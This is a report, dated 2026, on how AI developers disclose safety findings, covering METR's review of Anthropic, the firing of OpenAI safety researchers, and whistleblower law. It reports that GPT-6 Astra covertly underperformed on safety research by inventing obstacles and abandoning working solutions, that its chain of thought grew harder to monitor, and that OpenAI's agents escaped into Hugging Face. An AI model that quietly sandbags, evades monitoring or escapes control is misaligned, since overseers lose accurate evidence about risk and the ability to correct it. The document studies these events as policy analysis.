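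In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on July 15 was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An early warning is supposed to come before the danger, so agreement that the risk was low doesn't excuse omitting the warning.

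The public wording fairly stated Anthropic's central estimate but left out the uncertainty around it. That uncertainty was the important part, because Anthropic's own policy called for much stronger precautions at a figure of 2.

Competition is a poor explanation for this omission. Learning that Anthropic's acceleration might be slightly above 2 instead of slightly below it would not help a rival train a better model. Anthropic could have left the sentence out even if it had no rivals. It may have wanted to avoid questions about whether it had crossed its threshold, cut the sentence along with confidential figures nearby, or thought the central estimate was enough.

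### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had much better access in its next investigation. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Brinsa adds that METR had scores for unreleased models but did not ask for or receive access to the models themselves.

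METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the team shared this view, and METR would not have been surprised if the pace were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The main public evidence is an index that combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's models had improved on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well.

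Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, a figure in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9. An outsider who saw only the public models could reasonably have concluded that there was a single jump at Mythos Preview and no lasting change of pace.

Several figures for Anthropic's speed-up are in circulation, and they measure different things.

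| Figure | What it measures | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| 12 times | How much faster staff felt they worked in October with the best internal model | It comes from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji |
| 8 times | Code merged per day, compared with 2021–2024 | Coding is only part of research |
| 1.97 times | One leading indicator in the private August report | Outsiders cannot check the underlying figures |
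| 1.9 times | Growth in Anthropic's benchmark scores since October 2025 | Anthropic's progress before then may have been unusually slow |
| 1.4 times | The same growth with models from all developers included | Other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks |

METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause, but thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but now tried far more ideas with AI. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers saw early signs of such contributions.

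### Anthropic says it has met the threshold

On November 10, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

Whether Anthropic had already observed a doubling is debatable. According to Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra of METR, who was not part of the team at Anthropic, read the assessment and the policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold. But METR compared the recent pace with the average of an earlier period, while the policy also requires a comparison with the fastest sustained pace. If Anthropic's fastest sustained pace before AI helped much was 20 percent above that average, a recent pace of 1.9 times the average would be only about 1.6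 times the fastest pace, well short of double.

Anthropic's wording is therefore defensible. It is also convenient, because relying on expectations lets the company avoid conceding that its August report was wrong.

METR's findings had made silence awkward and may have prompted the announcement. Anthropic also had a legal reason to speak, since a company that sells shares to the public can be liable for a misleading filing. Unusually for a bad result, some investors may have welcomed this one, because a sharp speedup in research looks valuable to shareholders even though it looks dangerous to regulators. It is harder to explain why a company seeking investors would have understated the speedup in August, unless it sincerely believed the lower figure or worried more about the threshold than about its share price.

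If Anthropic meets the threshold, it must publish its progress on security, on monitoring its own development work, and on testing its models' behaviour. Its policy requires at least one outside reviewer to examine those reports, and the reviewer must be expert, experienced, credible, candid and disinterested. Anthropic is obliged to pause only if it also has the evidence about its rivals that its competitor-contingent clauses require.

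### What Anthropic may remove, and what it did remove

Anthropic's policy allows it to redact sensitive details from risk reports, such as its training methods and the organisations it works with. Outside review is meant to compensate for these redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The company gives evaluators deep access and has them publish their evidence and conclusions. In October Anthropic announced that a METR team now had access similar to an employee's. Evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess.

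The evaluators' freedom to publish has varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined whether Anthropic's models might themselves carry out sabotage. The reviewers worked under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or remove any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

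Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November assessment, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material mattered. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

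METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving capabilities and working on safety, but Anthropic dropped this midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The answer might have helped a rival plan its own budget. It might also have embarrassed Anthropic, which presents itself as unusually careful, or reflected well on it.

As in the Hugging Face investigation, METR acknowledged that criticising a developer could affect its own future access. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

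### A commercial secret that is also a hazard

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep out "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who serves as its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

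This is the clearest instance so far of competition reducing disclosure, and the company acknowledges it. The concern about accelerating rivals would not arise if Anthropic had none. It is unclear why Anthropic objects to accelerating them. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and that belief would be a sincere reason not to publish instructions for speeding up. Anthropic would also have a selfish reason to redact the same pages if it wanted to protect its lead.

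The invented Welsh filter was easier to disclose, because a developer could report that failure without revealing how to build a stronger model. The unwelcome finding here is that research is getting faster, and much of the evidence describes what is making it faster.

Outsiders can still look for indirect signs of why a developer redacted something. One is whether the developer shows the material to anyone who will keep it secure. Anthropic showed it to METR, which makes it less likely that the company was trying to hide bad news, at least about anything other than how it divides its computing power.

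Anthropic's choice of what to redact also fits a motive connected with rivals. It redacted material in the assessment of its research speed but left alone the review of whether its models might commit sabotage. If it had feared embarrassment, it should have been at least as ready to redact the sabotage review. The comparison is imperfect, because Jurkovic and colleagues, who wrote that review, had seen only the internal risk report and so had fewer secrets to give away.

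Neither sign distinguishes a commercial motive from a safety motive, but what Anthropic publishes later might. Training methods spread as researchers change jobs and rivals make the same discoveries, so the October evidence should lose most of its value to competitors within a few years. If Anthropic published it then, the present redactions would look more reasonable. A refusal at that point would suggest that the company was protecting something other than information useful to competitors.

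A quicker check would be for an independent evaluator to judge whether each redacted item would mainly help a competitor, an attacker or a critic of the company. METR could have done this because it had seen the originals, but Brinsa notes that it recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it. At present Anthropic both decides what to remove and explains why.

Both motives probably played a part in November, and both appear in McCandlish's defence. The August omission is more troubling, even though it involved a single sentence, because neither motive explains it well.

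### Who loses when only the verdict is public

METR wrote that the redactions left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". In September, Cotra (2026) had given three reasons for publishing such evidence in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. First, developers find it hard, socially and legally, to share details with each other in private, so they learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents. Second, publication lets outside scientists examine the evidence, and they would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than the developers' staff from faster AI development. Third, it lets readers judge whether an evaluator investigated rigorously or went easy on the developer, which they can't do if the evaluator publishes only a verdict.

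Cotra accepts that some redactions for intellectual property are unavoidable. She thought the Hugging Face report came close to the ideal because a careful reader could interpret the evidence roughly as well as its authors could. The November assessment fell well short of that ideal.

Redacting evidence of acceleration probably hinders learning between developers less than hiding a broken safeguard would, because the main thing rivals would learn from that evidence is how to speed up. The redaction does more harm to voters and lawmakers, who have to decide whether AI research is moving too fast to leave unregulated when the public evidence is consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly three times the old pace.

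### Bad news that nobody else would have found

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have also volunteered results that outsiders were unlikely to discover. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that help to stop people from using Claude to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic has promised in its policy to keep these filters at least as robust as the first ones it installed, so the admission concerned one of its firmest commitments. The company raised its risk rating, though the new rating was still no higher than "low".

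Anthropic was late to learn of the failure, and nothing in the public record suggests that it withheld the news because of a rival. But the episode does show that a risk rating is of little use when the company is mistaken about its own safeguards. The disclosure was also easy to miss in a 186-page document, and ai.rud.is described the change in the rating as "quiet".

OpenAI published an odder result on November 4, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026). Its staff had noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles when asked to help with some safety research. To measure this, OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks and varied the stated purpose. Astra completed about 16 percent of the graded items when the work was supposed to advance capabilities and about 10 percent when it was supposed to advance safety, and it didn't say that it was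 holding back. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. Some tasks involved, for example, teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right in many such cases. The gap had grown during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI didn't find the exact cause. Its monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

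Besides slowing down safety work, such a model could mislead its developer about risk. If a company asks it to look for weaknesses in a safeguard and it quietly makes little effort, the company may report in good faith that the safeguard is strong. Anthropic raises a related problem in its policy, warning that once AI does much of the research behind risk assessments, developers should consider whether AI has manipulated key evidence.

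### What the disclosures cost and what they earned

According to the earlier calculation, a developer reports a failure only if others are likely enough to discover it. Few outsiders could have noticed the classifier gap, and almost nobody outside OpenAI could have compared Astra's effort on different kinds of internal research. Both companies published anyway, so the calculation must omit some factor.

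The commercial cost of publishing the result may have been small. Most customers don't use Astra for safety research, although some might wonder whether it also holds back effort on other tasks without telling them. Some readers could even see the model's apparent scruples as flattering. OpenAI also published the result weeks after launch, too late to inform customers' decisions about adopting Astra at launch.

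OpenAI had already published unwelcome results at Astra's launch, which gave critics material to dispute its claim that Astra was "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". The newsletter Transformer drew attention to evidence that Astra was becoming harder to monitor by reading its chain of thought. Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, was "deeply worried" by this. References to being tested also appeared far more often in Astra's outputs than in GPT-5.6 Sol's, and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, concluded that this made its tests of Astra less informative.

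Anthropic's disclosures earned it some goodwill. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had been sceptical of the company's risk reports, but Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* praised the August one for including alarming information that Anthropic did not have to disclose, and found it moderately reassuring overall. Mowshowitz had expected mistakes at least as bad, but had not expected Anthropic to reveal them all. Such a reputation for honesty could help Anthropic commercially, though one commentator's approval does not show that customers will buy more.

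The November assessment brought Anthropic a more mixed response. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by Scripps News, reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, a broader claim than METR's finding about well-specified tasks. Mowshowitz congratulated Anthropic on allowing the investigation and accepted the redactions as necessary to get it. But he also urged Congress to subpoena the company for everything it knew, including the full report, which would not have existed if Anthropic had kept evaluators out.

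Mowshowitz's praise in August was conditional on Anthropic not silently omitting the worst of what it knew. The private version of that report contained a doubt that the public version lacked, but nothing close to a hidden catastrophe. METR could point out the difference only because Anthropic had given it both versions.

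## The OpenAI dismissals of 2026 and the law on whistleblowers

When a developer keeps a failure even from evaluators, outsiders mostly depend on an employee to tell them. An employee's decision to speak depends on what they have signed, what the law protects and what happened to the last person who spoke. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 drew public attention to these issues, but staff had been arguing with the company about them since 2024.

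### The exit agreements of 2024

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned after losing trust in OpenAI's leaders, refused to sign and expected to lose about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

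Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the provision, and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within days OpenAI dropped the provision and released most former employees from it.

Some of the people bound by the non-disparagement agreement were by then working for organisations that assess AI developers. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post about which former employees might still be bound, named several people at such organisations. Some replied that they had never signed. Beth Barnes, METR's head of research, said she had been released only recently. Another former employee had signed and later learned from lawyers that the agreement was probably unenforceable. But such a clause can keep people quiet without being tested in court, because few will risk their savings to find out whether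 it is valid.

Concern for OpenAI's reputation explains the clause banning criticism. The clause did nothing more to keep techniques from rivals, because OpenAI's confidentiality agreements already protected its technical secrets. This concern comes partly from race pressure, since OpenAI competes for customers, investors and staff who read what former employees write.

On June 4, 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, known as the "right to warn" letter. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws mostly concern illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to promise four things:

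- to make no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and not to punish critics through their equity
- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to let staff discuss risks openly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

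Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the signatories called the company reckless but offered few details. Readers could not tell whether confidentiality agreements kept the signatories from saying more or whether they had nothing specific to report.

That July, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. Anthropic also acknowledged that month that some of its own severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms. It said that it was removing the terms and that people who had signed the agreements were free to raise safety concerns.

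OpenAI had also fired two safety researchers earlier, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. The main official reason for firing Aschenbrenner, according to *OpenAI 8 the right to warn*, was that he had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers six months before. Aschenbrenner said the company told him he was being fired rather than warned because of a memo he had written about its security. OpenAI has said the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

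### Three dismissals in autumn 2026

The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1, 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. A spokesperson told CBS News that an investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

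All three worked on safety. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact during its outside review. Wang, a programme manager on the safety team, had coined the word "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies had signed a letter calling for such a slowdown.

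On October 8 the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, and each described the dismissal on social media. Their accounts differ from one another:

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him what he had said wrong |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, with a hint that he had leaked intellectual property | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
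| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting work and didn't remove it when she asked |

Korbak said he was told the reason for his dismissal only verbally. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning that their reasoning stays readable enough for people to spot dangerous plans. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Work on monitorability was an established part of the field. In July 2025, all three researchers had co-authored a paper arguing that developers can detect some risks by reading a model's chain of thought, though the method might be fragile.

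They also denied being the source of a September 1 article in The Information about concerns over monitoring Astra. They feared OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or reducing outside evaluators' access. They said the company's communications about the case had made their former colleagues afraid to speak.

OpenAI replied the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR that all three had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also shared a memo in which a research leader "strongly" agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter. OpenAI said it still intended to bring in outside evaluators.

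The Journal reported more details on October 22. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) relays its report that OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some researchers had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI considered Signal unapproved, but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. Greenblatt had helped to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, so the researchers had a legitimate reason to be in touch with him, though this doesn't show that every message was legitimate.

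### What is still undisclosed

OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, who received it, or which policies they broke. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026) describes suspected leaks of model designs. Either would interest a rival, but a description of the infrastructure could also be what an outside investigator needs to understand how agents escaped from it.

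Because the messages disappeared, OpenAI may not know everything the researchers sent. A company with valuable secrets has reason to object to disappearing messages even if nobody leaked anything. The researchers also can't produce the messages to show they were harmless.

OpenAI's lack of a public explanation is weak evidence against it. An employer that expects a lawsuit usually says little, and publishing the details could spread the information OpenAI wanted to protect. Its failure to give Korbak written reasons is harder to excuse, since he presumably knew whatever he was supposed to have disclosed. But Wang concedes that she still had access to the executive's inbox, so OpenAI had at least something to investigate. The published facts are consistent with a real breach of the rules, a pretext, or a breach that OpenAI would have forgiven in someone less outspoken.

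Race pressure is a good explanation for the dismissals if OpenAI was protecting designs, but embarrassment or liability explains them at least as well if it wanted to stop staff from discussing failures with outsiders. California's attorney general sent the company an investigative subpoena about cybersecurity incidents the same week the news broke.

On October 29, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked Altman what the three people OpenAI had dismissed had shared, with whom, and why that was grounds for firing them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and requested a promise not to fire people who share safety information.

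Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers also wrote in their letter that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers added that OpenAI didn't mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar on August 31.

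This is the most direct testimony so far that haste weakened OpenAI's safeguards, though a company can have reasons other than competition to keep a launch date. It also shows that employees warned top executives. The executives then failed to act on the warning and, it seems, to tell Congress about it. Nobody has publicly identified the two employees, and they may have no connection with the three OpenAI dismissed.

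### What California's SB 53 protects

California's Senate Bill 53, which sets whistleblower rules and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, took effect on January 1, 2026. The whistleblower rules apply to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some of these rules apply only to developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million. OpenAI is well over both thresholds.

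The law protects a "covered employee", defined as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include catastrophic harm, a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A researcher who studies monitoring plainly qualifies, but a salesperson who overhears that a safeguard has failed probably doesn't, and neither does an outside contractor.

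A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe one of two things, the first being that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. Such a risk must involve a single incident in which a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so in one of several listed ways, such as helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

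SB 53 also protects employees who report that a developer has broken the law's own transparency rules, which is often easier to show. Large developers must follow their published frameworks, and no frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An employee who reasonably believes that the company skipped a test promised in its framework can therefore report this without predicting a disaster. But this protection depends on how specific the framework is. If a company writes only that it "may consider" a test, an employee has no violation to report when the company decides against it.

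Employees may take such information to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. Journalists, outside evaluators and researchers at other companies are not on the list.

The law bars developers from using a policy or contract to prevent these disclosures, so it would void a clause like the one OpenAI whistleblowers complained about to the Securities and Exchange Commission. It does not forbid all non-disparagement agreements.

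If a developer retaliates, the employee can sue, ask the court for a temporary order while the case continues, and recover legal fees after winning. The employee only has to show that the protected disclosure was probably a contributing factor in the dismissal. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons, so an employer with mixed motives can easily lose.

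An older provision, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, protects all employees who report a suspected violation of law to a government agency or to a superior. It also applies when an employer retaliates because it believes someone may make such a report. However, it doesn't stop an employer from acting against an employee who breaches trade secret confidentiality, which is close to what OpenAI alleges.

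New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, has no whistleblower rules of its own, but the state's general labour law protects employees, former employees and independent contractors who tell a supervisor or public body about illegal conduct or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It covers a wider group of people than SB 53 does.

### Anonymous reporting inside the company

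SB 53 also requires large developers to give covered employees an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out anyone accused in the report concerned.

The quarterly rule makes it harder for middle managers to hold back a warning, much as the nuclear institute's practice of reporting directly to utility boards does. But three months is a long time for an AI developer. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about six weeks after a team first noticed the agents' message board, so a report made in late May might not have reached the directors until after the break-in.

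A complaint channel also helps only if someone sees a reason to complain. The on-call staff who investigated the June 27 alert thought the test could safely continue, so they would have had no wrongdoing to report anonymously.

Some developers had such channels before the law required them. OpenAI set up an anonymous hotline and published its policy on raising concerns after the controversy of 2024. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that, of seven leading AI companies, only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy in full. Anthropic's scaling policy has for some years allowed anonymous reports that the company is not following it. OpenAI's record shows that a published policy reveals little about practice, since the company faced accusations of retaliation in 2026 despite having the most transparent policy the year before.

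Anonymity is also hard to keep in a small team. If five people know about a test result and one of them reports it, the managers can probably guess who it was. Monthly updates don't prevent this, and a ban on retaliation helps only if the employee is willing to go to court.

### Does the law cover the dismissed researchers?

On the known facts, SB 53 probably doesn't protect the conduct OpenAI objected to. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, wrote in a post quoted by Nolan that California law protects whistleblowers who go to the government or report inside their company, but not those who go to private third parties or the press. He knew of no law that protected disclosures to outside safety organisations, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He withheld judgment on whether OpenAI was right to dismiss the researchers.

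| Element of an SB 53 claim | What is known | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Covered employee | Korbak and Balesni investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and Wang managed programmes on the safety team | Probably yes for Korbak and Balesni, arguable for Wang |
| Protected recipient | The reported contacts were with METR and Greenblatt | No, unless there were also reports to superiors or the government |
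| Protected information | Neither side has described it | Cannot be decided |
| Link to the dismissal | OpenAI cites breaches of policy, and the researchers cite their safety work | Cannot be decided |

METR does not seem to count as a protected recipient, although OpenAI had invited it to investigate and it was doing what an internal investigator is meant to do under the law. The text refers to "another covered employee" with authority to investigate or correct the problem. METR's staff were not OpenAI employees, and they had no power to correct anything. Greenblatt's position was the same, and any chats outside the agreed investigation would fit the statute even less well.

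Korbak's better argument is a simpler one, largely separate from whistleblowing, that OpenAI authorised his conversations with METR. This holds if OpenAI told him to talk to METR and he stayed within his instructions, but neither the instructions nor what he said is public.

Whether the information qualifies for protection is just as uncertain. A diagram of OpenAI's computing infrastructure isn't evidence of catastrophic risk on its face, but it might support a reasonable belief in a specific and substantial danger if it showed that agents could avoid the company's monitors, particularly after the July break-in. Evidence that OpenAI had broken its Frontier Governance Framework would qualify more easily. However alarming the information, SB 53 would not protect its disclosure to someone the law doesn't cover as a recipient.

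The researchers could also have a claim if one of them had warned a manager about a qualifying danger and that warning contributed to the dismissal. OpenAI would then have to meet the demanding standard of proof. The three say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken or for working with outside groups, so such a warning is plausible, but they haven't published one. They could also argue under the older law that OpenAI feared they would talk to the attorney general, but the only public support for that is the timing of the subpoena. Their October 8 letter to OpenAI's safety leadership can't have caused the dismissals, because they sent it afterward.

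The two employees who warned executives about monitoring are a much better fit for SB 53. They told people with authority over the company's tests about a danger that soon proved real. If they were covered employees and gave the warning after the law took effect, they would have had a strong case if OpenAI had punished them for it. There is no report that OpenAI did so.

### European protection and the AI Office

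The European Union's whistleblower directive of 2019 is broader. Since August 2, 2026, it has applied to breaches of the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. Member states have implemented the directive through national laws, so details vary.

The law protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including former employees, job applicants, shareholders, and people who work for contractors and suppliers. They need reasonable grounds to believe the information was true when they reported it. A "breach" can be an act that plainly violates a rule or one that defeats the rule's purpose, which suits a field where developers write many of the detailed rules themselves.

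Employees may report internally or go straight to the authorities. Organisations with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. People who report to an EU body receive the same protection as those who report to a national authority. This matters for AI because the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. In November 2025 the office opened an encrypted tool that accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language and lets the office ask the sender further questions.

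The directive even protects people who go public if the authorities did not act in time, or if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the breach poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public. It also protects them if going to the authorities would carry a risk of retaliation or offer little prospect of effective action. This protection is close to the fourth request in the "right to warn" letter, and SB 53 has nothing like it.

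Even so, a private message to METR would probably fall outside the directive, because METR is not an authority and a private message isn't a public disclosure. The directive might protect METR's own staff if they told the AI Office about something they had found during their work at a developer. SB 53 would not cover them, because they are not the developer's employees.

Anyone can send the AI Office a report, but the main difficulty for a researcher in San Francisco is that European law probably would not restore a job held under a California contract. The directive is most useful to staff at the developers' European offices, who may be further from the most sensitive research.

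### Bills before Congress

No federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley and a bipartisan group introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees, former employees and independent contractors nationwide who report to federal regulators, law enforcement, Congress or their own superiors.

The bill has a lower threshold than SB 53. It would protect reports of a developer's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, without any minimum number of deaths. It would also protect reports of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI. A dismissed employee would complain to the Department of Labor first and could sue in federal court if the department took more than 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay. Employers could not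 make staff sign these rights away.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23, 2026, left out the industry-wide whistleblower protections that an earlier discussion draft had contained. It did include a confidential way for any member of the public to report an incident to the Commerce Department. Employees could have used this channel, but the bill would not have stopped their employer from firing them afterwards.

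Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, and their supporters will have to reintroduce them. Neither bill would have protected disclosures to METR.

### Keeping techniques from rivals

Companies have a serious argument for controlling what staff tell outsiders. A researcher who describes a failure may accidentally reveal how a model works, and nobody can undo the disclosure. Researchers often move between evaluators and developers, so a friendly outsider may work for a rival next year. If every employee could decide alone which outside groups to tell about a problem, a developer would struggle to protect confidential information. Companies also have some reason to fear spying, since the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room, according to Free Press Journal.

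This is a good argument against protecting every disclosure to a private group, but it is much weaker against disclosures to government. An attorney general doesn't build AI models, and a confidential report gives competitors nothing to copy. Federal law already lets a person reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. The European directive likewise protects people from liability for revealing trade secrets if they needed to do so to expose a breach and followed the directive's conditions.

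An attorney general may not understand a whistleblower's report. Suppose a researcher suspects that a new training method has made a model's written reasoning less reliable, and the evidence is a set of transcripts that colleagues interpret differently. METR or Redwood could judge this in days, while a state lawyer might need months to find someone who can. Lawmakers left expert evaluators off the list of protected recipients, so they protected the reports that are easiest to recognise as wrongdoing but neglected the ambiguous findings that specialists could learn most from.

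The "right to warn" letter suggested a solution when it asked for a channel to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. A law could name approved evaluators as protected recipients and require them to keep trade secrets, hold no shares in developers, and stop their staff from moving straight to a competitor. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would already have licensed organisations to assess the largest developers, so Congress would not need to create a new body. Developers would lose some control over what evaluators learn, but evaluators would still keep the information from rivals.

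Such an arrangement would also have helped with the dispute at OpenAI. A trusted outsider could have looked at whatever evidence remained and said whether it concerned model designs or safety failures, without publishing either.

### Does protection lead to more reports?

Nobody has measured the effect of whistleblower protection at frontier developers, and the evidence from other industries is mixed. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and found that employees had exposed 17 percent of them. Of the employees whose names became public, 82 percent said they had been fired, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly.

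Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to expose fraud. In health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can receive a share of the money it recovers, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent elsewhere. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. SB 53 offers no reward, and a senior AI researcher's equity can be worth far more than a court would award for a lost job.

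Legal protection can also be weak in practice. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave employees of listed American companies a right to complain of retaliation for reporting fraud. Moberly (2007), in *Unfulfilled Expectations*, found that in the first three years employees won only 3.6 percent of the cases decided by Labor Department investigators. Some complaints were surely weak, but many failed for technical reasons, such as a missed deadline or an employer the law didn't cover. SB 53's narrow definitions of employee, recipient and risk leave similar gaps.

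There is better evidence that people report more when retaliation hurts them less. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) found that when American states raised unemployment benefits, making job loss less costly, workers there filed more complaints about unsafe workplaces. The study concerned ordinary workplaces and public benefits, but it suggests that fear of losing income keeps some people quiet.

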